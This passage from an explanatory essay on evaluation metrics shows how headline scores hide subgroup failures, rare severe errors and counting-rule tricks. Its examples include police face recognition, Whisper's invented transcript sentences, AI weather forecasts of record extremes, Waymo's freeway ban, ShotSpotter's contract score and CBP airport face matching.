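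CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, cites the inspection's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% in 2024 if both figures cover the same systems. The 74% figure again does not measure how many of the matches were correct.

The replacement algorithm comes from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's second *Summary* (2025) reports that the laboratory found settings at which it is highly accurate with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026. By November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and said forces would start adopting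 it "from next year".

The later wording overstates the test result. A test may find no statistically significant difference because none exists or because the test is too small to detect one. When the laboratory tested the old software at a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White women, and the laboratory judged the variation between groups too small to be significant. The result for the new algorithm also holds only at certain settings. The Home Office leaves later changes to those settings to the police as "a matter of operational policy", and in 2024 the police used that discretion to undo the correction.

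### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

The laboratory could compare groups because its volunteers had given their ethnicity, gender and age, but many datasets have no label for the group that matters. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem hidden stratification. One of their examples is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on the image. The model's ROC area was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did better on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The dataset's labels recorded the collapsed lung but not the drain, so the overall score did not show this difference.

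The drain is an example of a spurious correlation, a feature that tends to accompany the right answer in the data but isn't what the model should detect. Relying on such a feature can raise the overall score. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several image datasets, in which typically 90% of the training cases came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group. In one dataset, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so a model could do well by using the background but would then be wrong about outdoor cats.

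Liang and colleagues found ranges in which models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. A developer who picks the model with the highest overall accuracy may not notice the loss on the minority. If the majority makes up 90% of the data and the minority 10%, a gain of one percentage point on the majority raises overall accuracy as long as the minority loses less than nine points.

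Liang and colleagues knew which images belonged to the minority. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues at MIT have since developed OODSelect, a method that searches for problem subgroups without such labels. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a different setting than the training data.) Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes how it works:

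1. The researchers train thousands of models on data from one setting, such as a hospital, and measure each model's accuracy there.
2. They run all the models on data from a second setting.
3. They look for cases in the second setting that the models with the highest accuracy in the first tend to get wrong.
4. They separate out cases that are simply hard to classify, so that what remains points to spurious correlations.

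Salaudeen and colleagues found that the best model on average could be the worst one for between 6% and 75% of the data from a new setting. Earlier work had generally assumed that models keep the same ranking from one setting to the next, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The ranking may appear to hold when results are averaged over all the patients of a second hospital. But chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. The researchers also found such subsets in images of cancer tissue and in hate speech detection.

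A model that ranks worst among thousands might be only slightly worse than the others. OODSelect also picks its cases after seeing how the models did on them, so it is likely to find such cases in almost any dataset. The pleural patients are more persuasive evidence than the 75%, because a doctor can recognise the group and a hospital can test a model on new members of it.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed theoretically that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal, making accuracy in the first setting negatively correlated with accuracy in the second. Choosing the model with the best score in the first setting would then be worse than choosing at random.

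### Kinds of task are subgroups too

An AI agent's average success rate can also hide the kinds of work it does poorly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team that mostly writes serving code would greatly overestimate how much the agents could do without help if it planned around the 46% average.

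The 46% covers tasks of a particular length, while the figures for kinds of work may also cover tasks of other lengths, so it should not be treated as an average of the other two figures. If monitoring jobs tend to be shorter than coding jobs, part of the gap between 79% and 25% could come from length rather than from the kind of work. A report that breaks down a score should state whether the parts together cover the same tasks as the overall score.

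An agent's average success rate depends on the mix of tasks it is given. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers give it equal numbers of each, it scores 52%. If three quarters of the tasks are coding, it scores 38.5%. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the score can rise simply because they have learned which ones the agent does well.

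A difference in the mix of tasks can even reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent is better at both kinds of work, with 85% on monitoring and 30% on coding. If its users give it four coding tasks for every monitoring task, it scores 41% overall. The first agent, with four monitoring tasks for every coding task, scores 68%. A buyer who saw only these totals would choose the first agent, although it is worse at both kinds of work. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

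### Where to stop dividing

Testing every subgroup does not fully solve the problem, partly because the number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Two genders, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 combinations, and the laboratory's volunteers would average about 16 per combination. Lighting, camera angle and picture quality could also matter as much as any of these attributes.

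Small groups also give noisy figures. The 9.9% rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 5% or 15%. The laboratory ran thousands of searches, but its sample included only 60 Black women. There must have been nearly 600 searches for these women, and if all of them had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points. The actual standard error is probably larger because photographs of the same woman tend to produce the same mistake.

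Sampling noise makes the worst group look worse than it is. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 95% for each of 24 groups and is tested on 100 cases from each. The lowest-scoring group would typically score about 90% by chance alone, and someone who reported only that score would wrongly suggest that the system was failing that group.

Repeated testing creates a similar problem. At the usual 5% significance level, a test wrongly shows a difference one time in 20 when there is none, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one false finding. The laboratory acknowledged the issue but saw no need for a correction. A strict correction would divide the 5% by the 12 main comparisons, lowering the threshold to about 0.4%. The differences in false positives between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would easily meet that threshold, but the overall difference between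 women and men, with a p-value of 2.5%, would not.

Comparing many groups also makes a dramatic ratio easy to find. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that a leading face recognition system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Such a ratio can be huge when both rates are tiny, and it can shrink as the problem gets worse. At a threshold of 0.8, the UK software made false matches about 100 times as often for Black women as for White women, with rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. At 0.7, the ratio was less than five, but the result was clearly worse for Black women because the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%. Reports should therefore give the rates themselves and the number of people they are based on.

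Testing by group is still better than relying on a single average, which hides failures in small groups. But these problems are a reason to choose the groups before the test, by asking who could be harmed and what might confuse the system, and to collect enough cases from each. Searches such as OODSelect can suggest further groups, which need testing on fresh data.

Closing one gap can open another. At a threshold of 0.8, recall was almost the same for all three ethnic groups, but false positive rates differed widely. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but recall was 98% for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. The group that did worst also changed, from Black women, who had the highest false positive rate at 0.8, to Black men, whose recall at 0.9 was 83%. A false positive can send police to the home of someone with no connection to the crime, while a missed match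 leaves a suspect unidentified and perhaps a victim's case unsolved.

When an illness is more common in one group than another, sometimes no threshold can make a tool perform equally on every measure. The hospital's working tool has the same recall and specificity in the specialist clinic as in general screening, but its precision is 81.6% in the clinic and 28.8% in screening because the illness is more common in the clinic. If these were two groups of patients in one hospital, the tool would have the same error rates for both, but its alarms would be much less reliable for the screening group. Equalising precision at the same recall would require a much lower false positive rate in the screening group, so the error rates would no longer be equal. A requirement that a tool perform "equally well for all groups" therefore has to specify which measure should be equal.

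## Errors that cost more than others, and how many tests it takes to rule them out

Accuracy weights all errors equally, and most other headline metrics do the same with the errors they cover. Recall, for instance, gives a patient whose illness would have cleared up on its own the same weight as one who dies of it.

A buyer who can say how bad each kind of error is can compare tools by their expected cost instead:

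expected cost per case = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The miss rate is one minus recall, and the false alarm rate is one minus specificity. Suppose the hospital considers a missed illness 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so it assigns a penalty of 50 to each miss and 1 to each false alarm. The working tool's average penalty is then 0.01 × 0.20 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.1198 per patient, or 1,198 for all 10,000. The always-healthy rule misses all 100 sick patients, for a total penalty of 5,000. This is more than four times the tool's total, although the rule is more accurate.

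The choice of tool depends only on the ratio between the two costs:

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Always "healthy" | Stricter threshold | Working tool | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 218 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 500 | 290 | 298 | 9,900 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,540 | 1,198 | 9,900 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 25,040 | 10,198 | 9,900 |

The top row counts all errors equally, so it ranks the options by accuracy. The working tool has the lowest cost whenever a miss costs between about 5.3 and 485 times as much as a false alarm, so the hospital doesn't need a precise ratio. Doctors who put it at 20 would buy the same tool, and set the same one of these two thresholds, as doctors who put it at 200.

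The costs also determine when the tool should raise an alarm. If its scores are reliable probabilities, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of illness times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability of health times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the tool should flag anyone whose probability of illness is above 1/51, or about 2%. With equal costs, the threshold would be 50%.

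### Who decides what an error costs

People have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and they have reasons to disagree. A hospital might ask its doctors, its patients or whoever pays for the treatment. Doctors who see the late-stage cases may consider a miss very serious, while false alarms add to the workload of a clinic that has to fit in the follow-up appointments. Raising the threshold in the UK police's face search lost investigators leads, and lowering it put people in the database at greater risk of false matches. General Hazen made a similar judgement when he stopped the tornado forecasts.

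A requirement stated as accuracy gives an error that causes a death the same weight as one that wastes an appointment, a ratio of 1. Some people object to putting the two on one scale, but a contract that specifies only accuracy already does so.

One way round the objection is to set separate minimum recognition rates. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) gives the example of a car's camera system that must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night. The daytime minimum is higher for pedestrians because the paper gives them priority on busy daytime streets. These minimums still trade one kind of error against another, but engineers can test them without agreeing on how much worse one error is than another.

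Errors of the same kind can also differ in severity. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They warn that with AI agents most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average severity then depends mostly on events so rare that a test may include none of them.

### Invented sentences in accurate transcripts

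The standard score for speech transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a system adds a five-word threat that nobody spoke, its score is the same as if it had misheard five words.

OpenAI released its Whisper transcription model in September 2022 with tests showing that it was more accurate than its competitors. The company claimed near "human level robustness and accuracy", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through the model for *Careless Whisper* (2024). The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In its transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%), Whisper added words or whole sentences that nobody had spoken, though the rest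 of the transcript was often highly accurate.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful, or about 71 recordings. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". It added made-up names, relationships and medical conditions to other transcripts.

The recordings contained roughly 189,000 words. If each of the 71 harmful inventions was 15 words long, together they would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the word error rate. A buyer comparing two services with rates of 5.0% and 5.6% would have no reason to suspect that the difference consisted of invented violence and diagnoses.

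The 1.4% figure may be too low for these recordings, because the researchers looked for passages that changed between two runs and could have missed invented text that was the same both times. It may be too high for ordinary speech, because about 41% of the recordings came from people with aphasia, who often pause for longer, and invented text was more common when speakers did so.

Since then researchers have concentrated on recordings with no speech, where any text is an invention. Word error rate can't be calculated for these recordings because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of speechless recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via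 Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same version on their own set of sounds. The gap between the figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on which sounds the testers choose. Neither figure applies to normal speech.

Aparin and colleagues then reduced the rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity, though this slightly raised the word error rate on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. These results confirm that the word error rate is a poor measure of this fault, since developers can remove most of the inventions while the score stays the same or gets slightly worse.

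Newer speech systems have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested some on files containing only noise, and three, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for between 25% and 29% of the files. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper is still widely used and that developers have trained other models on its transcripts, which could give those models the same fault.

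### Weather models and record heat

AI weather models raised a similar concern, but here researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the models or in the comparison. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

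They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, roughly the period of the models' training data. Then they collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

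Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But on the record-breaking cases alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin.

The overall score could not have revealed this. With two forecast times a day, the grid gives about 179 million cases for 2020, of which 0.09% are heat records. The score is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. If a model's error is typically 2°C, doubling it on every heat record would raise the score from 2°C to about 2.003°C.

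Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. They expected newer probabilistic models, which assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, to have similar difficulties. In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. An outside scientist points out in the same article that the AI models tested were an older generation.

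Two replies published in October 2026 argue that the older AI models did what they were trained to do, which was to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so a model could estimate the odds perfectly and still never forecast a record. HRES simulates one possible future, which will sometimes be the 42°C one. Scoring only the days when the record was broken gives HRES credit for those forecasts and ignores the days when it predicted a record that never came. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. They also compared precision and recall, which take false alarms into account, and HRES still did better.

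*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two probabilistic AI systems with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based simulations. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Three days ahead, the AI systems scored 24% and 21% better than the ensemble on record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every simulation in the ensemble, while 9–17% were hotter than every forecast from the better AI system. But a standard statistical correction lowered the ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so most of that gap came from using uncorrected output. At weather stations, the AI systems still missed about half of the records entirely, and the uncorrected ensemble missed 62–63%.

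*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that four AI ensembles scored better than a physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, with mixed results for wind. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of the gain of WeatherNext 2, one of the four, came from cases in which no record fell and it had given a record less probability than the physics-based ensemble had. When records did fall, its forecasts scored 3% worse. A score designed for extremes can therefore improve even if forecasts of the extremes that happen do not.

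The ranking can also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of the older models for 2020, switching the reference dataset reversed the ranking of the AI models and HRES on temperature. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that even the older AI models carry more information about extremes in most settings, once a statistical adjustment has turned every model's output into probabilities.

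Newer evidence favours probabilistic AI models for record heat, but the question remains open for wind. A weather service buying a model for heat warnings would learn little from the model's average temperature error. It could instead ask for the Brier score of the model's forecasts of whether a dangerous temperature will be exceeded, calculated over all days, and the share of dangerous days the model missed.

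### Waymo's crash record and its freeway ban

In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a video showed one trying to get past police holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told Fortune there had been no injuries or collisions, and paused freeway rides across the country. It had already halted them in California once that year after safety problems. The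 ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

The 82% figure is good evidence about injury crashes as a whole. Such crashes are common enough that chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap over 270 million miles, though the result depends on how Waymo chose the comparable drivers. The figure is also an average over all the roads the cars use. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so the average could hide a poor record on freeways, just as it can hide a small subgroup's errors.

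The freeway incidents don't contradict the figure, because it counts only crashes that cause injuries. They show that the cars repeated a dangerous mistake in a recognisable situation. The reports don't include how many construction zones the cars passed through safely, so we can't tell how often the mistake happens, and they don't show whether human drivers do better there. Pan and colleagues note more generally that a list of incidents gives no failure rate unless someone also records the miles driven or tasks attempted.

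The regulator had reason to act without knowing the error rate. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed could kill a road worker, and cars that share software can all repeat the mistake until the company fixes it. Cars can perform excellently on average and still have a fault that needs fixing before they go back on the freeway.

### How many clean tests are enough

A tool can meet a requirement by luck, even when the requirement measures the right error. Suppose a contract requires 90% recall, and a tool finds 90 of 100 ill patients in the acceptance test. The 95% confidence interval for its true recall, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests, runs from about 83% to 94%. A tool with a true recall of 85% would find at least 90 patients and pass about one time in ten, and one with a true recall of exactly 90% would fail about 42% of the time.

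To show with 95% confidence that its recall is above 90%, a tool must find at least 96 of the 100 ill patients. But a tool with a true recall of 95% would miss that mark more than half the time. With only 100 ill patients, the contract therefore can't reliably protect both the hospital from accepting a bad tool and the supplier from having a good one rejected.

When a test produces no failures at all, there is a simple rule for what it proves. If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

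upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tool that finds all of 100 ill patients could still have a miss rate of 3%. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more, and so showing 99% reliability, takes 299 ill patients without a single miss. In a population where 1% are ill, the hospital would have to screen about 29,900 people to find them.

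| Miss rate to rule out | Ill patients needed with no miss | Ill patients needed with one miss | People to screen for the no-miss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 299,500 |

To have a good chance of passing, a tool needs a true miss rate well below the limit it is tested against. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it would get through 299 patients without a miss only 22% of the time. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time.

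Ruling out errors in a small subgroup takes more tests. In the hospital's population, only 20 of the 10,000 patients are both ill and under 40. A tool that found all 20 could still miss 14% of such patients in future. To rule out a miss rate of 1% among them, the hospital would have to screen about 150,000 people.

Rare and severe errors are just as hard to rule out. In Koenecke and colleagues' study, about 0.5% of Whisper's transcripts contained harmful invented text. A buyer who tested Whisper on 100 similar recordings would have had a 58% chance of seeing no such errors, and would have needed about 550 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even if a test of 1,000 recordings found none, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 300 harmful transcripts a year at a hospital that makes 100,000.

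The same arithmetic limits what Waymo's mileage can show about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Even if nobody had died in 270 million driverless miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million, so the record could not establish a rate lower than that.

All these figures assume that cases are independent, but real failures tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. When the events were treated as independent, the rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. After a correction for the extra variation, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Clustering of that size would roughly double the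 number of cases a test needs.

### Testing the dangerous cases on purpose

Random testing is a slow way to learn about rare dangers. If a hazard occurs in one case in 10,000, a test of 10,000 random cases has a 37% chance of not including it. A tester can instead collect or stage 299 examples of the hazard. If the system handles them all, its failure rate on that hazard is probably below 1%. At that rate, a hazard that occurs in one case in 1,000 would cause a failure in at most about one case in 100,000. Random testing would need about 300,000 cases without a failure to support the same bound.

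Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests where failure is most likely or most severe. They describe running the system through many more tasks than it would normally handle, feeding it corrupted or hostile inputs, and imposing difficult conditions such as bad weather or broken software tools. A targeted test set for transcription would include long pauses, background noise and silence, while one for a robotaxi would include closed lanes, cones in unusual positions and police directing traffic.

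A score on a test set of the hardest cases doesn't measure average performance. A system that fails 10% of them may fail very few ordinary cases, and converting one failure rate into the other requires knowing how common each hazard is. Filming one set of cones from 299 angles is also closer to running one test than 299, because the cases have to differ in ways that could affect whether the system fails.

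Tests can cover only the hazards people have thought of, and there are many of these. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision. Testing each of them to the 1% level would take about 440,000 tests without a failure, not counting combinations such as rain at night. The people who decide how serious each kind of error is therefore also have to decide which hazards to test fully and which to test with only a handful of examples.

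Test results may also become outdated when a system changes, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever the change could affect. Waymo cannot drive another 270 million miles after every software update, but it can rerun a set of construction zones overnight in simulation. However, developers who see the results each time may end up fitting the system to those particular zones.

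## Counting rules: which cases enter the score

A large test that measures the right errors can still mislead if the score leaves out the cases that went wrong. Calculating recall, for example, requires deciding what counts as a real event and what counts as finding it. Two US government requirements, one for detecting gunfire and one for matching faces at airports, had exact formulas and formal tests. The systems tested against them did well on the main score largely because it excluded certain cases.

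### New York's gunshot detector

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. New York has more than 2,000 of its sensors. Software classifies each loud bang, and a company employee has less than a minute to confirm or change the classification. If the employee decides the sound was a gunshot, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) receives an alert and sends officers.

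When the NYPD renewed the contract in 2021, it added a performance requirement. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, sets out the terms. ShotSpotter must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers, apart from silenced and very small-calibre weapons, and locate it to within 25 metres. This sounds like a recall of 90%, but the formula for checking it is different:

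score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

A missed shooting is a confirmed shooting that the sensors did not detect. A wrongly dismissed shooting is one that the sensors detected but the software or the reviewer mistook for something else. The formula counts every alert, including false ones, so each false alert adds one to both the numerator and the denominator and raises the score. To measure recall, the formula would have to count only the alerts that were real shootings.

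The monthly figures for Manhattan in 2022 show how much the number of alerts matters:

| Month | Alerts | Shootings missed or wrongly dismissed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 105 | 30 | 78% |
| July | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| August | 153 | 17 | 90% |

The 90% target took effect in March 2022, but the auditors applied the formula to earlier months too. In February, 165 more alerts of any kind would have raised the score to 90%, because 270 alerts / (270 alerts + 30 missed shootings) = 0.9. ShotSpotter missed almost the same number of shootings in July and August, but it met the target only in August, when it sent 58 more alerts. The score would be the same whether those alerts were for real shootings or fireworks. A system that missed every shooting would still reach 90% if it sent nine false alerts for each shooting.

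The formula also gives the reviewer a reason to send an alert when in doubt. An alert raises the score whether it is right or wrong, while dismissing the sound leaves the score unchanged at best and lowers it if the police later confirm a shooting. If a borough's score falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the city receives a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, but it receives nothing for false alerts. Even so, reviewers dismiss most of the sounds that reach them.

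Misses are harder to count than alerts because a missed shooting enters the score only if the police learn of it some other way, usually from a 911 call or a patrol. The company behind ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking (2025), says more than 80% of gunfire can go unreported to 911. If the police heard about only a fifth of the shootings ShotSpotter missed, the 30 known misses in February would mean there were about 150 in total. The score would then be 41%, even if all 105 alerts were real.

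### Unconfirmed alerts

From January to June 2023, ShotSpotter scored above 90% in all five boroughs, but the police confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 13% of alerts. Officers responded to 940 alerts across the city in June. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), found 47 to be something else, such as firecrackers (5%), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm, assuming one officer went to each.

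The NYPD objected that confirmed shootings are a poor measure of the system. The department counts only what officers find at the scene. Later evidence may show that an unconfirmed alert was a shooting, but the department does not track how often this happens. The objection has some force, since people can fire a gun without hitting anything or leaving a casing. ShotSpotter's precision in June was 95% if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were real shootings, and 13% if none were. A 911 call reporting a shooting also counts as confirmation, so some of the 122 confirmed alerts could have been for fireworks that a neighbour mistook for shots.

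The uncertainty affects recall too. In July 2022, police across the city confirmed 20% of alerts as shootings. If the share was the same in Manhattan, 19 of its 95 alerts were confirmed shootings. ShotSpotter missed 18 other confirmed shootings there. Counting only confirmed shootings gives a recall of about 51%, compared with 84% under the contract's counting rule. The true figure depends on how many unconfirmed alerts were real shootings and how many missed shootings nobody reported.

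The NYPD values ShotSpotter mainly for getting officers to a scene sooner. The auditors found that in June 2023 officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The NYPD replied that the real difference is larger, because people may wait minutes before calling. ShotSpotter also detected 33 confirmed shootings that nobody reported to 911, about one for every 28 alerts. That count comes closer than the contract's score to measuring what the system adds, and the city could weigh it against the time officers spend responding to alerts.

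The auditors recommended a better standard and a fuller evaluation before the contract expired in December 2024. The NYPD said it was open to a better standard but that nobody had proposed one, and that failing to renew might endanger the public. In February 2025 the city's comptroller, Brad Lander, refused to register the renewal. His reasons were procedural, including an extra one-year option that the city's rules did not allow. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (New York City Comptroller, 2025) states that the audit played no part.

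In the same announcement, Lander complained of false positives that send officers out "nearly 87 percent of the time". That figure counts every unconfirmed alert as false, but the audit does not show that they all were. SoundThinking replied the next day that the NYPD had already disproved the audit's statistics and that its contracts carry financial penalties for poor performance. The contracts do include such penalties, but they depend on the score, which false alerts raise.

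Less than two weeks later, the company announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. It described its obligation as a "90% accuracy rate" and reported an average of 94% for 2024. This appears to be the contract's score. If so, a reader who thought it meant that 94% of alerts were gunfire would be badly misled. SoundThinking's accounts for the first half of 2026 record two three-year renewals with the NYPD in early 2025. The NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026), a policy document updated in February 2026, describes the system as still in use. MarketBeat reported in March that the company's chief executive said the city's next budget left the agreement "fully intact".

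### The travellers nobody photographed

The formula in the airport requirement was not faulty, because US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) set separate minimums for photographing travellers and for matching the photographs. The system failed to meet the minimum for photographing travellers.

CBP has to keep records of foreign nationals leaving the country, partly to identify people who overstay their visas. At participating departure gates, a camera photographs each traveller, and software compares the picture with photographs of the people booked on the flight. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, describes a formal test at airports in Detroit, New York and Orlando in May and June 2019:

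| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed travellers whom the software correctly matched | at least 90% | 98% |
| Travellers whom it matched to someone else | at most 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| Travellers in scope whom the cameras photographed | at least 97% | about 80% |

Multiplying the first and third rows gives the share of travellers in scope whom the system identified, which is 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78%. The result is approximate because the 98% comes from more than 1,800 flights over seven months, and the 80% may come from a different set. A system that just met both minimums would have identified 87%. Better matching software could not have closed the gap, because even a perfect match rate would have raised the total only to 80%.

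The denominator of the 80% is also limited to in-scope travellers on flights by participating airlines. US citizens, most Canadians, and anyone under 14 or over 79 are out of scope.

Some photographs were missing because cameras were broken or equipment was wrongly configured. Others were missing because airline staff skipped families and people in wheelchairs to speed up boarding, and checked their passports by eye. CBP's testers recommended standards for the cameras so that they could photograph people of all heights. If the people staff skipped were also harder to photograph well, the match rate for everyone would have been below 98%.

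GAO staff watched five flights in 2019. On one, poor lighting and camera problems kept the software from matching about a quarter of the travellers, even after several attempts. CBP learned of the problem from GAO. At the time, CBP was checking two randomly chosen flights per airport each week and had no automatic alert for flights that fell below the minimum.

The system met all four requirements that CBP had named as essential to the programme: the two match rates, availability and capacity. It missed the requirement for photographing travellers, but that was in a second group, so the testers could still rate the system "effective with limitations". A summary of only the essential requirements would have shown complete success.

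The test director of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, reviewed the results in December 2019. He found that the system accurately collected the records the law required but brought no clear, measurable benefit to CBP's existing work at airports. Officers were not using the notifications they received when a traveller failed to match, because these did not show whether the traveller was of interest to them. CBP had originally required the system to support enforcement and identify overstays, but had since assigned those tasks to other systems.

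The director would normally have rated such a programme "not operationally effective", but he created a new category, "potential to be operationally effective". His reason was that a photograph makes a departure record more reliable than the airline's report alone, which could help CBP find overstays later. CBP replied that making those records was the system's main purpose, and the department approved the system for all airports the same month.

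CBP planned no further action on the missing photographs and expected the rate to improve as staff and travellers got used to the cameras. In July 2022, GAO reported that officials planned to remove the 97% requirement. The officials said that airlines take part voluntarily and that CBP lacked the staff to monitor every gate. These are reasonable explanations for the shortfall, but without the requirement, the system could meet its remaining targets without photographing any more travellers.

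### Answering only the easy cases

The departure gates' coverage, the share of cases answered, was about 80%, and the shortfall was mostly due to staff and equipment. A system can also lower its own coverage by declining to answer when it is unsure, called selective classification or abstaining.

Suppose the hospital's supplier changes the working tool so that it returns "no result" for the 500 patients it is least certain about. Of these, 40 are ill, and the tool had been finding 25 and missing 15. The other 460 are healthy, and it had been wrongly flagging 150 of them.

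| | Answers for all 10,000 | Answers for 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered cases | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Recall on answered cases | 80% | 91.7% |
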